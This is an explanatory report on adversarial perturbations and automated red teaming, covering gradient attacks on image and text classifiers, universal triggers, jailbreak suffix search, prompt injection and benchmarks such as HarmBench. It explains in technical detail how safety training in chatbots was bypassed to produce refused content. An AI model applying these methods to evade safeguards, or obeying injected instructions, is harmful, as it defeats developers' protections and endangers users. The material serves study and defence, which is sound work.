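# Adversarial perturbations and automated red teaming: how the two kinds of attack on AI models differ

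## The two kinds of attack and the terms needed to compare them

Adversarial perturbations and automated red teaming are both ways of finding inputs that make an AI model fail. An adversarial perturbation is a change, limited in size or meaning, that an attacker makes to an existing input to cause an error. Automated red teaming uses an algorithm or another model to search for inputs that make a generative model, such as a chatbot, produce a specified unwanted output. Work on perturbations began with spam filters and image recognition, where each input has a correct answer. Automated red teaming developed around language models, which write free text that can be harmful without being incorrect. The two fields borrow methods from each other, and researchers disagree about whether they study the same problem.

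The standard example of a perturbation is an altered photograph. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, labelled correctly, and changed the pixels by amounts too small to see. AlexNet then labelled the altered pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

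In a typical red-teaming case, a chatbot gives help it would normally refuse. ChatGPT and similar systems decline direct requests for instructions for building a weapon. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left requests of this kind unchanged and used an algorithm to generate a string of text to add after them. With the string added, ChatGPT, Bard, Claude and Llama-2-Chat all produced harmful material that their developers had trained them to refuse. An input that makes a model do this is called a jailbreak.

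### Models, losses and distances

A classifier is a function f that assigns each input x a single label, f(x), from a fixed set. For an image, x is a list of numbers that record the brightness of each colour at each pixel. Each input normally has one correct label, so checking the answer is easy.

A generative model's output is open-ended. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats until the reply is complete. Here f(x) stands for the whole reply to a prompt x. Chatbots usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal on one attempt and compliance on the next. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for automated red teaming, avoids this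 variation by always taking the most probable token, so each prompt has exactly one reply.

Attackers often track an attack's progress with a loss, a number that measures how far a model's output is from some chosen answer. A common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to that answer. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each number the loss depends on, and it shows which small adjustments would raise or lower the loss fastest. Developers train a model by following the gradient with respect to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker can instead leave the weights unchanged and take the gradient with respect to the input.

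In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used gradients to move every pixel of an image slightly in the direction that raises the loss on the correct label. Zou and colleagues used gradients to lower a different loss, the negative log-probability that the chatbot's reply opens by agreeing to the request. The search is harder with text because an attacker can adjust a pixel slightly but can only replace a token with another token.

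Calling a change to an input "small" requires a measure of distance. Researchers write the change as δ, a list of numbers to add to the input, and its size as ‖δ‖. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number, while the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm used. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. Shifting every one of them by 8/255, a common limit in image research, gives a maximum norm of about 0.03 and a Euclidean norm of about 12. Changing just one number from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 under both norms.

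A perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, so its value means little without the distance used to measure that change. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, with a maximum-norm budget of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

The size of a perturbation also matters much less than its direction. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Changes chosen to cause errors, with roughly a sixteenth of the noise's spread, reduced another small network's accuracy to zero.

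### Safety training and access to the model

Chat models learn to refuse late in their development. A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it scraped from the internet, that contains plenty of objectionable material. Developers then apply safety training, which uses example answers and ratings from people or other models to teach the model to identify harmful requests and decline them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) note in *GPT-Red*, a paper on OpenAI's automated red-teaming system, that current frontier models may also give a safe answer instead of refusing. Zou and colleagues describe safety training as an after-the-fact repair of a model that can already produce harmful content. On that view, the model still has this capability after training, and a jailbreak is an input that gets it to produce such content despite the repair.

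In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to override what its developer or user asked for. The unwanted output may be an action, such as sending private data to an outside server, rather than forbidden content. The system that Wallace and colleagues built searches for both jailbreaks and prompt injections.

An attacker's options also depend on access to the model. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's weights and can compute gradients, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and look at outputs. Mazeika and colleagues add a third possibility, no access, in which the attacker prepares inputs on other models and relies on them to work on the target. Zou and colleagues had the weights of Vicuna, an open chat model, and their method brought out 99 of 100 harmful behaviours on it. Strings they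 composed on open models also often worked on commercial chatbots whose weights they had never seen.

### The two failure conditions

The table sets out when each kind of attack succeeds.

| | Adversarial perturbation | Automated red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | a model f, an input x with correct label y, a budget ε | a model f, a target behaviour b, a judge J |
| The attack succeeds if | there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that f(x + δ) ≠ y | there is an x such that J(f(x), b) = 1 |

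A perturbation attack succeeds if some change to the given input, no larger than the budget, makes the model give an answer other than the original input's correct label. A red-teaming attack succeeds if at least one input produces an output that the judge counts as the target behaviour, which is the unwanted output or action the attacker is trying to bring about.

The letter x appears in both conditions, but in the perturbation condition it is fixed before the attack begins and the attacker chooses only δ, while in the red-teaming condition the attacker searches for x itself. So only the perturbation condition refers to a given input that the model already handles correctly. Szegedy and colleagues include this requirement in their definition by starting from a correctly classified image. Without it, any image the model already misclassified would count as a successful attack, even if the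 attacker changed nothing.

Red teaming has no such starting point. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, trained one language model to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a chatbot. In one run, the attacking model converged on questions about what you would do if you were invisible, and the chatbot replied offensively more than 40% of the time. The attacking model did not produce these questions by altering harmless ones, so there was no earlier, well-answered version to compare them with.

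The starting input x also determines which output counts as correct. Its label is y, so f(x + δ) ≠ y is a mistake only if y is still the right label after the change. A small budget usually ensures this, because imperceptible changes to a photograph do not normally change what it shows. Researchers call a change that keeps the meaning intact semantics-preserving. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that if the attacker may swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog, the model is not wrong to give a new label. They add that a harmful reply is unwanted whatever the prompt was, which is why research on jailbreaks rarely limits the attacker in the same way.

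Red teaming has no correct label to check against, so it needs a judge, a model or rule that decides whether an output counts. Perez and colleagues give an example of each, a classifier trained to recognise offensive replies and a short program that checks a reply for a social security number. A judge can still count outputs that don't matter. For example, it may count the output when a user pastes in harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, but Rando and colleagues observe that such a prompt reveals no meaningful new vulnerability.

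The two conditions also differ in scope. Researchers test the perturbation condition separately for each picture in a test set, and a classifier can resist attack on some pictures and fail on others. The red-teaming condition covers every possible input, so one successful attack shows that the model can fail for a given behaviour.

### The narrow sense of "red teaming"

In ordinary use, red teaming is much broader. The entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers any structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. People do much of this work by hand. OpenAI has brought in outside testers for its frontier models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic released,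 with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), 38,961 attacks from their own red teaming of models of three sizes.

This broad sense would make the comparison pointless, because if red teaming is any organised search for flaws, perturbations are one of its tools. *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of the field by Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), lists adversarial attacks among the methods a red team can use, alongside jailbreaks and prompt injections.

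This report compares adversarial perturbations with a narrower kind of red teaming, which Mazeika and colleagues call targeted red teaming. Someone specifies a behaviour in advance, and a method optimises inputs to make a generative model produce it. From here on, "red teaming" means targeted red teaming in which an algorithm or a model does the search. A test case is an input that the method produces and gives to the model under attack.

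Mazeika and colleagues treat Perez and colleagues' search for offensive chatbot replies as having a single broad target behaviour, but they find that three other tasks in the same paper do not directly fit this framing. Those tasks look for leaked training data, for real phone numbers and email addresses that the chatbot wrongly gives out as contact details, and for groups of people whom the chatbot discusses more offensively than others.

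### From spam filters to language models

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than modern neural networks. At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning spam filter could learn which words to add to a spam email to get it past another filter. The added words changed the label, but the email still served the spammer's purpose. Rando and colleagues place spam evasion among the field's early problems, which had clear attacker goals and simple models.

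In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues demonstrated gradient-based attacks on classifiers that included neural networks. That December, Szegedy and colleagues reported their results on image networks and named the altered pictures "adversarial examples". The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one, that causes the network to give the wrong output.

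In February 2022, Perez and colleagues introduced the use of language models to attack other language models. In their simplest experiment, a model that had not been trained for the task wrote half a million questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies as offensive. The researchers described this method as related to adversarial examples but different in purpose. Earlier attacks on text had tended to produce arbitrary or unintelligible inputs, whereas Perez and colleagues wanted fluent questions that would show where and why a chatbot behaves badly.

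Until July 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, and research on adversarial attacks was a largely separate line of work. That month, Zou and colleagues used gradients to generate jailbreaks automatically. In 2024, *HarmBench* explicitly listed differences between perturbations and red teaming.

The most heavily trained attacker made public so far is GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026. It learned by playing against a population of models that were learning to resist it, in a training run comparable in scale to some of the company's largest runs for refining a model after its initial training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red found a working prompt injection against GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model, in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

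## Adversarial perturbations: small changes to images and text that flip a prediction

The main argument for studying perturbations is that if a change too small for anyone to notice alters a model's answer, the model cannot be recognising things the way people do. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from such failures that even classifiers with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts that determine the correct label. They compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village, a false front, because the classifiers work well on ordinary data but fail on inputs that rarely occur naturally.

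An ordinary image file stores each pixel value in 8 bits, so it discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier therefore shouldn't give different labels to two inputs that differ by less than this at every pixel, whether or not a person could see the difference.

Limiting the size of the change also makes the failure measurable. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for setting a limit. It can reflect practical constraints, such as an attacker's need to go undetected. It also makes the test meaningful, since an attacker with no limit could swap in a different picture. Once researchers set a limit, they can report a model's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under the strongest perturbation they can find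 within that limit. A shared limit lets different teams compare their results, though real attackers may have no reason to keep their changes small.

### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues treated the attack as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change δ that would make the classifier answer l:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every value in x + δ between 0 and 1.

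The limits of 0 and 1 keep the result a valid picture. This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so the researchers minimised a simpler quantity, c·‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l). The first term grows with the size of the change, and the second shrinks as the network assigns a higher probability to the wrong label l. The researchers adjusted c, which sets the balance between the two terms, to find a small change that still produced the label l.

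The search succeeded on every image the researchers tried, in every network they studied. Each network may have had its own quirks from the details of its training. To test this explanation, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained separate networks on each half. They then altered test images to fool one network and showed the altered images to the others.

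At their original size, the changes fooled a network trained on the other half of the data only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, raised that network's error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size. A network with a different design, trained on the same half as the original, misclassified 98% of the enlarged examples. The smallest changes were mostly specific to one network, but slightly larger ones exposed weaknesses that the networks shared. Because of these shared weaknesses, an attacker who can't see a model's weights can still prepare perturbations on a different model.

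### One step along the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues' search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues found a much faster method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), by first working out the best attack on a linear classifier.

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score:

score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

It might answer "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Adding a change δ to the input shifts the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. Suppose that the attacker may change each value by at most ε and wants to raise the score as much as possible. Each term in this sum depends on only one δᵢ, so the attacker can choose them separately. If a weight is positive, the best choice is to raise that input value by ε, and if the weight is negative, the best choice is to lower it by ε. In symbols, δᵢ = ε·sign(wᵢ). Every term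 then adds ε times the size of its weight. If the n weights have an average size of m, the total shift is

ε·m·n.

Consider a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. It has three colour values per pixel, so n = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. Let the average weight size be 0.01 and the budget 8/255, which Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images of this size. The largest possible shift is then

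8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

No colour value changes by more than about 3% of its range, but the effect on the answer can be large. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the logistic function, a score of 0.5 means a 62% probability of "cat". An attacker who lowers the score by 0.96 reduces that probability to 39%, and the answer changes to "dog".

Random noise does far less damage. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01 and each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically shifts by only about 0.017. An attacker does more damage by making thousands of tiny changes that all push the score the same way. This advantage grows with the size of the image. With the same average weight and the same limit on each change, an attacker can shift the score by about 47 on an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

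A neural network isn't linear, but over a short enough distance its loss behaves almost as if it were. If J(θ, x, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with correct label y, then for small changes

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y),

where ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient now plays the part that the weights played in the linear case, so the same reasoning gives the attack:

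δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

The whole attack takes a single gradient computation.

On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this single step raised a simple linear classifier's error rate to 99.9%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range and easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues justify the choice by noting that each MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits. The results show that the network fails on changes that don't affect a person's answer, which is a weaker finding than failure on changes that nobody can see.

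Researchers disagree about why the attack works so well on neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in pockets of very low probability, which ordinary test images almost never hit. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are too linear, and took the success of their fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs little computation, as evidence. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption of linearity. It reports that images and their FGSM versions lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The linear approximation is therefore useful for finding attacks but doesn't fully explain why they exist.

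*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes another explanation, in which networks rely on features that predict the label but that a small change can disrupt. A fooled model may therefore have learned a real pattern in its training data that people don't use. Theorists have also looked for results that apply to whole families of networks, and the main result of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* is stated in its title.

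### Many steps within the same budget

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and then moves as far as the budget allows. If the loss curves along the way, this can be a poor choice. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and checks the gradient again before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, presented both methods as ways of solving the same problem, which is to find the allowed change that makes the loss as large as possible:

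maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here L is the loss, and the size of δ is the largest change to any single value. PGD works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any value is now more than ε away from its original value, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection that gives the method its name.
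5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the loss stops rising.

In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))),

where Π stands for the projection. Take a pixel value of 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2. If the method starts at the original image and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 and then stays there. If the gradient changes direction after two steps, the value goes back down, which FGSM has no way of doing.

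The loss of a neural network can have many separate peaks, so PGD might stop at a low one and miss a much higher one nearby. Mądry and colleagues checked this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses, and none reached a dramatically higher loss than the rest. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could still exist, and only a mathematical proof, called a certificate, could rule them out. They also used PGD to generate examples for adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks on its current state.

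One-step and many-step attacks still differ widely in success rate in recent measurements. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255. They computed all gradients on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and tested the altered photographs on that network and others. The table gives the percentage of altered photographs that each network misclassified. The ten-step attack is PGD without the random start. The last attack adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction, and adjusts each gradient using the gradients at nearby points.

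| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| Ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum and adjusted gradients | 99.6 | 70.8 | 31.9 |

Ten-step attacks fooled ResNet-50 almost every time. But the same pictures fooled VGG-16, another network of the same general type, less often than the one-step pictures did. They also had little effect on ViT, which uses the transformer design found in language models. Adjusting the gradients reversed much of this drop in success. An attacker who has an undefended image classifier's weights can thus still fool it almost every time, while one without them needs more elaborate methods and succeeds less often.

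### Why text is harder

None of these methods works directly on text, because an attacker can't change a token slightly. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers. But a small step along that gradient usually leads to a list that doesn't correspond to any token. So the attacker has to choose among whole replacements, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. With 50 possible replacements for each of ten words, there are about 10¹⁷ versions of a sentence.

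Setting a budget is also harder. The simplest measure of distance between two texts is the number of characters or words that differ. But replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" reverses the meaning by changing one word, while a paraphrase can change almost every word and keep the meaning. Schwinn and colleagues say that edit distance and similar measures fail to capture meaning, and *Silent Guardian* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also describes distance between texts as difficult to define.

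Limiting an attack to small pixel changes usually keeps an image's correct label the same, but limiting the number of changed words does not reliably do this for text. Researchers who attack text classifiers therefore also check whether the meaning has changed, and the value of their results depends on how well those checks work.

### Swapping characters and words

One way around the problem is to change individual characters, since people can usually read a misspelled word. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how to use gradients to choose the changes. Their method represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position shows which character it is. Replacing the letter a with the letter b means changing the 1 in a's position to 0 and the 0 in b's position to 1. The estimated effect on the loss J is therefore the slope for b minus the slope for a:

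estimated change in loss = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾.

A single gradient computation provides all these slopes, so the attacker can compare every possible swap in the text without running the model on each one. Inserting or deleting a character shifts all the later characters in the word by one place, so HotFlip treats each insertion or deletion as a series of swaps. To find several changes that work well together, it uses beam search, which keeps a short list of the most promising combinations and extends each one.

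The researchers tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. They let it change up to 10% of the characters in an article, but not in ways that produced another real word, since that is more likely to alter the meaning. On average, it needed to change only about 4% of characters. In a test limited to swaps, it fooled the undefended classifier 98% of the time. The changes affected people much less. Crowd workers sorting 600 original and altered articles had a median accuracy of 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the altered versions.

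The classifier fails because it builds its representation of a word from the word's characters, and changing one character can make that representation resemble a different word's. When HotFlip removed the first letter of "lowered", the words with the closest representations were "powered" and "empowered".

Ebrahimi and colleagues then tried swapping whole words in film reviews. They required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and they left common words such as "the" alone. Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. The contrast with the 98% for characters shows how much an attack's success can depend on how strictly the researchers protect the meaning. It doesn't mean that word-based classifiers are safe, because the two tests used different models and different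 limits.

TextFooler, a word-swapping attack from 2019, had looser limits and was much more successful. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for attackers who can see a model's confidence scores but not its weights. It first deletes each word in turn and records how much the model's confidence drops, which shows which words matter most. Starting with the most important word, it then does the following:

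1. It collects up to 50 likely synonyms, using word embeddings designed for this purpose.
2. It discards any with a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses a separate model to check that the new sentence is close enough in meaning to the old one.
4. If any candidate changes the classifier's answer, it picks the one that best preserves the meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

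The attack cut the accuracy of BERT, then one of the best language models for classification, from 97.0% to 6.6% on Yelp reviews. It changed about 14% of the words and used an average of 827 queries per review. The attack depended on its ranking of words. On a set of short film reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy to 11.5%, but when it changed the same share of words at random, accuracy was still 68.3%.

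Jin and colleagues also asked people to check 100 altered sentences from each of two tasks. People gave the altered sentence the same label as the original 92% of the time on film reviews and 85% of the time on natural language inference, where the question is whether one sentence follows from another. In the second task, swapping a word for one with a similar meaning can change the correct answer. In the researchers' example, "a kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but "a girl is running" does not. A model that changes its answer after the attack replaces "kid" with "girl" is therefore right to do so.

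This kind of attack also works on models that generate text. Zhao and colleagues used it to protect writing from misuse, such as attempts to infer an author's personal details. They replaced tokens in a passage with close alternatives, including letters in a different case and similar-looking symbols, to make a language model end its reply before writing anything. The loss was the negative log-probability that the model's first token would be the special marker that ends a reply. In some settings, the altered passages made open models such as Vicuna return empty replies almost every time. The attack still starts from a given text and limits how far it may change, even though the target model doesn't choose from a fixed set of labels.

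Other methods rewrite whole sentences. One, SCPN, uses a model trained to paraphrase a sentence to fit a given grammatical template. Another, AdvFever, applies hand-written rules that should preserve the meaning, such as turning a statement into one that begins "There exists". Paraphrases can avoid the awkward synonyms of word-swapping attacks, but they change so much of the text that limiting the number of altered words is no longer useful.

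### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) made the most thorough check of these attacks in *Adversarial GLUE*. They ran a range of attacks on five tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language tests, to build a harder version called AdvGLUE. The tasks cover the sentiment of film reviews, whether two questions mean the same thing, and three forms of natural language inference. They report that around 90% of the examples from most attacks either changed the original meaning or misled human annotators as well.

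The detailed figures support a weaker conclusion. The researchers filtered the examples in several stages, and people saw only those that had passed the automatic stages. The table shows the results for five word-level attacks, including TextFooler. The percentages are averages over the attacks, and the ranges cover the five tasks.

| Outcome | Share of examples |
|---|---|
| Removed automatically: did not also fool two other models | 41–64% |
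| Removed automatically: more than 15% of words changed | 16–39% |
| Removed by people: fewer than four of five annotators agreed on a label | 6–9% |
| Removed by people: annotators agreed on a different label from the original | 3–6% |
| Kept | 5–10% |

Most of the removed examples failed an automatic test that reveals little about their meaning. An example may be valid even if it fools one model but not two others, and a sentence may keep its meaning with 20% of its words changed. Annotators saw only about a fifth of all the examples and rejected between 53% and 71% of those, depending on the task, or about 10% to 14% of the total. So most of the word-level examples that people reviewed were invalid or ambiguous, but the 90% figure also includes many that nobody reviewed.

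Some of the human rejections reflect how hard the tasks are rather than what the attack did. When the same pool of workers labelled 100 unaltered examples from each task, their majority vote differed from the official answer 5% to 15% of the time. The clearest sign that an example's meaning changed is that people agreed on a different label, which happened for about 18% to 31% of the examples they saw.

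AdvGLUE's annotators rejected about 63% of the TextFooler film-review examples that reached them, whereas Jin and colleagues, who designed TextFooler, had found 92% agreement on labels. AdvGLUE had a stricter standard, since at least four of five annotators had to agree. Its automatic filter may also have contributed, because it kept only examples that fooled several models. If an attack reverses the meaning of a sentence, every good model should change its answer, so the filter could favour invalid examples. Annotators rejected only about 22% of the film-review examples from TextBugger, an attack based on typos, which fits the small effect that HotFlip's character changes had on readers.

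The sentence-level attacks also had problems. On film reviews, AdvFever's meaning-preserving rules changed the model's answer in fewer than 1% of cases. SCPN's paraphrases changed it in 65% of cases, but about 89% of those successful paraphrases failed the filtering.

Models still did badly on the examples that survived. ELECTRA, a language model that the researchers hadn't used to create any of them, averaged 93.2 on the ordinary GLUE tasks and 41.7 on AdvGLUE. The best model they tested, DeBERTa, fell from 92.7 to 60.9. The AdvGLUE averages also include some examples written by people or built from templates. Invalid examples had made text classifiers look weaker than they were, but the models of 2021 were still clearly vulnerable.

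### Triggers that work on many inputs

Each text attack described so far uses a change tailored to a particular passage. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a universal trigger, a short sequence of tokens that would cause the same error when placed in front of any input. It is the text version of earlier image perturbations that work on many pictures.

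If t is an ordinary input, a is the trigger and ỹ is the label that the attacker wants, the aim is to

minimise the average of L(ỹ, f(a; t)) over all inputs t in a dataset,

where a; t means the trigger followed by the input. The search begins with a filler such as "the the the". At each round, it places the current trigger in front of a batch of examples and averages the gradients. Then, as in HotFlip, it uses them to estimate which replacement for each token would lower the loss most. It tests the best candidates on the batch with a beam search and repeats the process until the trigger stops improving.

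On a film-review classifier, the search produced a trigger of three unrelated words that cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. The researchers had blocked words that express an opinion, so the trigger couldn't work by simply adding a negative remark. Longer triggers reduced accuracy more but are easier to notice. One word cut accuracy to 46%, and ten cut it to 13%.

The results were even more extreme on natural language inference. Putting the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one model label 99.4% of true conclusions as contradictions. "Nobody" could arguably change the meaning of a sentence, but "championship", which has nothing to do with negation, lowered accuracy almost as much. The triggers also worked on a model that was not used to find them. They had much less effect on pairs that really were contradictory, lowering accuracy by only about 8 to 19 percentage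 points on average. Wallace and colleagues traced this pattern to biases in the training data. In this case the attack showed what the models had learned in general, which perturbing one sentence could not have done.

Because these triggers are ungrammatical, simple checks can often detect them. Later researchers tried to make them less conspicuous. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) reports triggers that were effective and looked natural to human readers. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same goal and also reports retraining models on the resulting triggers.

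A universal trigger still needs an input to attach to, but it no longer depends on which one. Wallace and colleagues also attacked GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, looking for a trigger that would make it write racist text whatever the user typed next. At first they averaged over many examples of user input, as they had done for classifiers. They then left out the user's text and optimised the trigger against thirty racist statements they had written, so the search no longer involved an original input, a correct label or a meaning to preserve. The results were similar, and a trigger found on a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters also worked on one with 345 million.

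## Automated red teaming: searching for any input that produces a harmful output

Automated red teaming studies attackers who can send a model any input, not just an altered version of an existing one. This freedom matters because people use generative models in many ways. A public chatbot receives ordinary questions, pasted documents, code, nonsense and deliberate provocation. Some replies, such as working malware, are unacceptable whatever the input. A test limited to small changes in ordinary inputs would miss most of the situations in which a model might produce such replies.

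People also can't write enough tests by hand. Perez and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after users got it to send racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Hand-written tests cover only what people think of, and they become less useful once developers train models to pass them. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) argues that an automated attacker can cover a wider range of situations and adapt to each model's weaknesses. OpenAI says in its announcement of GPT-Red that human testing can't supply attacks in the volume and variety needed to train a robust model.

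### The problem as HarmBench defines it

HarmBench, the 2024 benchmark by Mazeika and colleagues, divides the task into parts that researchers can vary separately. Someone first specifies a behaviour b that the model should never exhibit. The test then has three steps:

1. A red-teaming method g takes the behaviour and produces test cases x₁, x₂, …, x_N.
2. The target model f replies to each test case with up to 512 tokens.
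3. A judge J returns 1 if a reply counts as the behaviour and 0 if it does not.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the average of the judge's verdicts:

ASR(b, g, f) = (1/N) · Σ J(f(xᵢ), b), summed over i = 1 to N.

If a method produces 20 test cases and five of them cause the behaviour, its attack success rate (ASR) is 25%. ASR is calculated per test case, so a method that breaks a model with one test case in 200 has an ASR of only 0.5%.

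The benchmark has 510 behaviours. Of these, 200 are plain requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of background and 110 come with an image. In one behaviour with background, the model receives a profile of a voter and a request for an email to persuade her that a political party stuffed ballot boxes. The researchers based the behaviours on the usage policies of four AI companies. They tried to leave out anything that many people might want for good reasons, such as help writing encryption software.

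HarmBench also aims to include many behaviours that would give users harmful help they couldn't get from a search engine. One of its researchers searched Google for answers to 20 behaviours from each of several collections. The searches found answers for half of the sample from AdvBench, an earlier collection of harmful requests, but for none of the sampled HarmBench behaviours that come with background information.

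For most behaviours, a test case succeeds if the model's reply is a clear attempt at the behaviour, even a poor one such as malware with a bug. This rule separates a model's safety training from its competence, since otherwise a weak model would look safe just because it makes mistakes. For copyright behaviours, the judge instead checks whether the protected text appears in the reply.

Red-teaming methods differ mainly in what they optimise.

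| Approach | What the method optimises | What the attacker needs from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and filtering questions | In the simplest version, nothing: the judge picks out the successes afterwards | Replies |
| Token search | The probability that the reply opens by agreeing to the request | Weights |
| Prompt revision | The judge's score on a single request | Replies |
| Reinforcement learning | The attacker's average reward over many attempts | Replies |

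### Writing questions and filtering the replies

Perez and colleagues used Gopher, a DeepMind language model, as both the attacker that wrote the questions and the chatbot that answered them. They trained a much smaller version of Gopher as a classifier to pick out offensive replies, using conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots.

The researchers compared four ways of writing the questions. The simplest was zero-shot generation, in which they gave the attacker the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. Of the half a million questions it wrote, 3.7% drew offensive replies. The attacker had no information about which questions worked, so the result shows how often fairly ordinary questions led this chatbot to reply offensively.

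The second method, few-shot generation, put five of the earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples. It picked each one with a probability proportional to

e^(r/T), with T = 0.1,

where r is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the chatbot's reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with r = 0.1. This drew offensive replies more often, and the questions remained about as varied as before.

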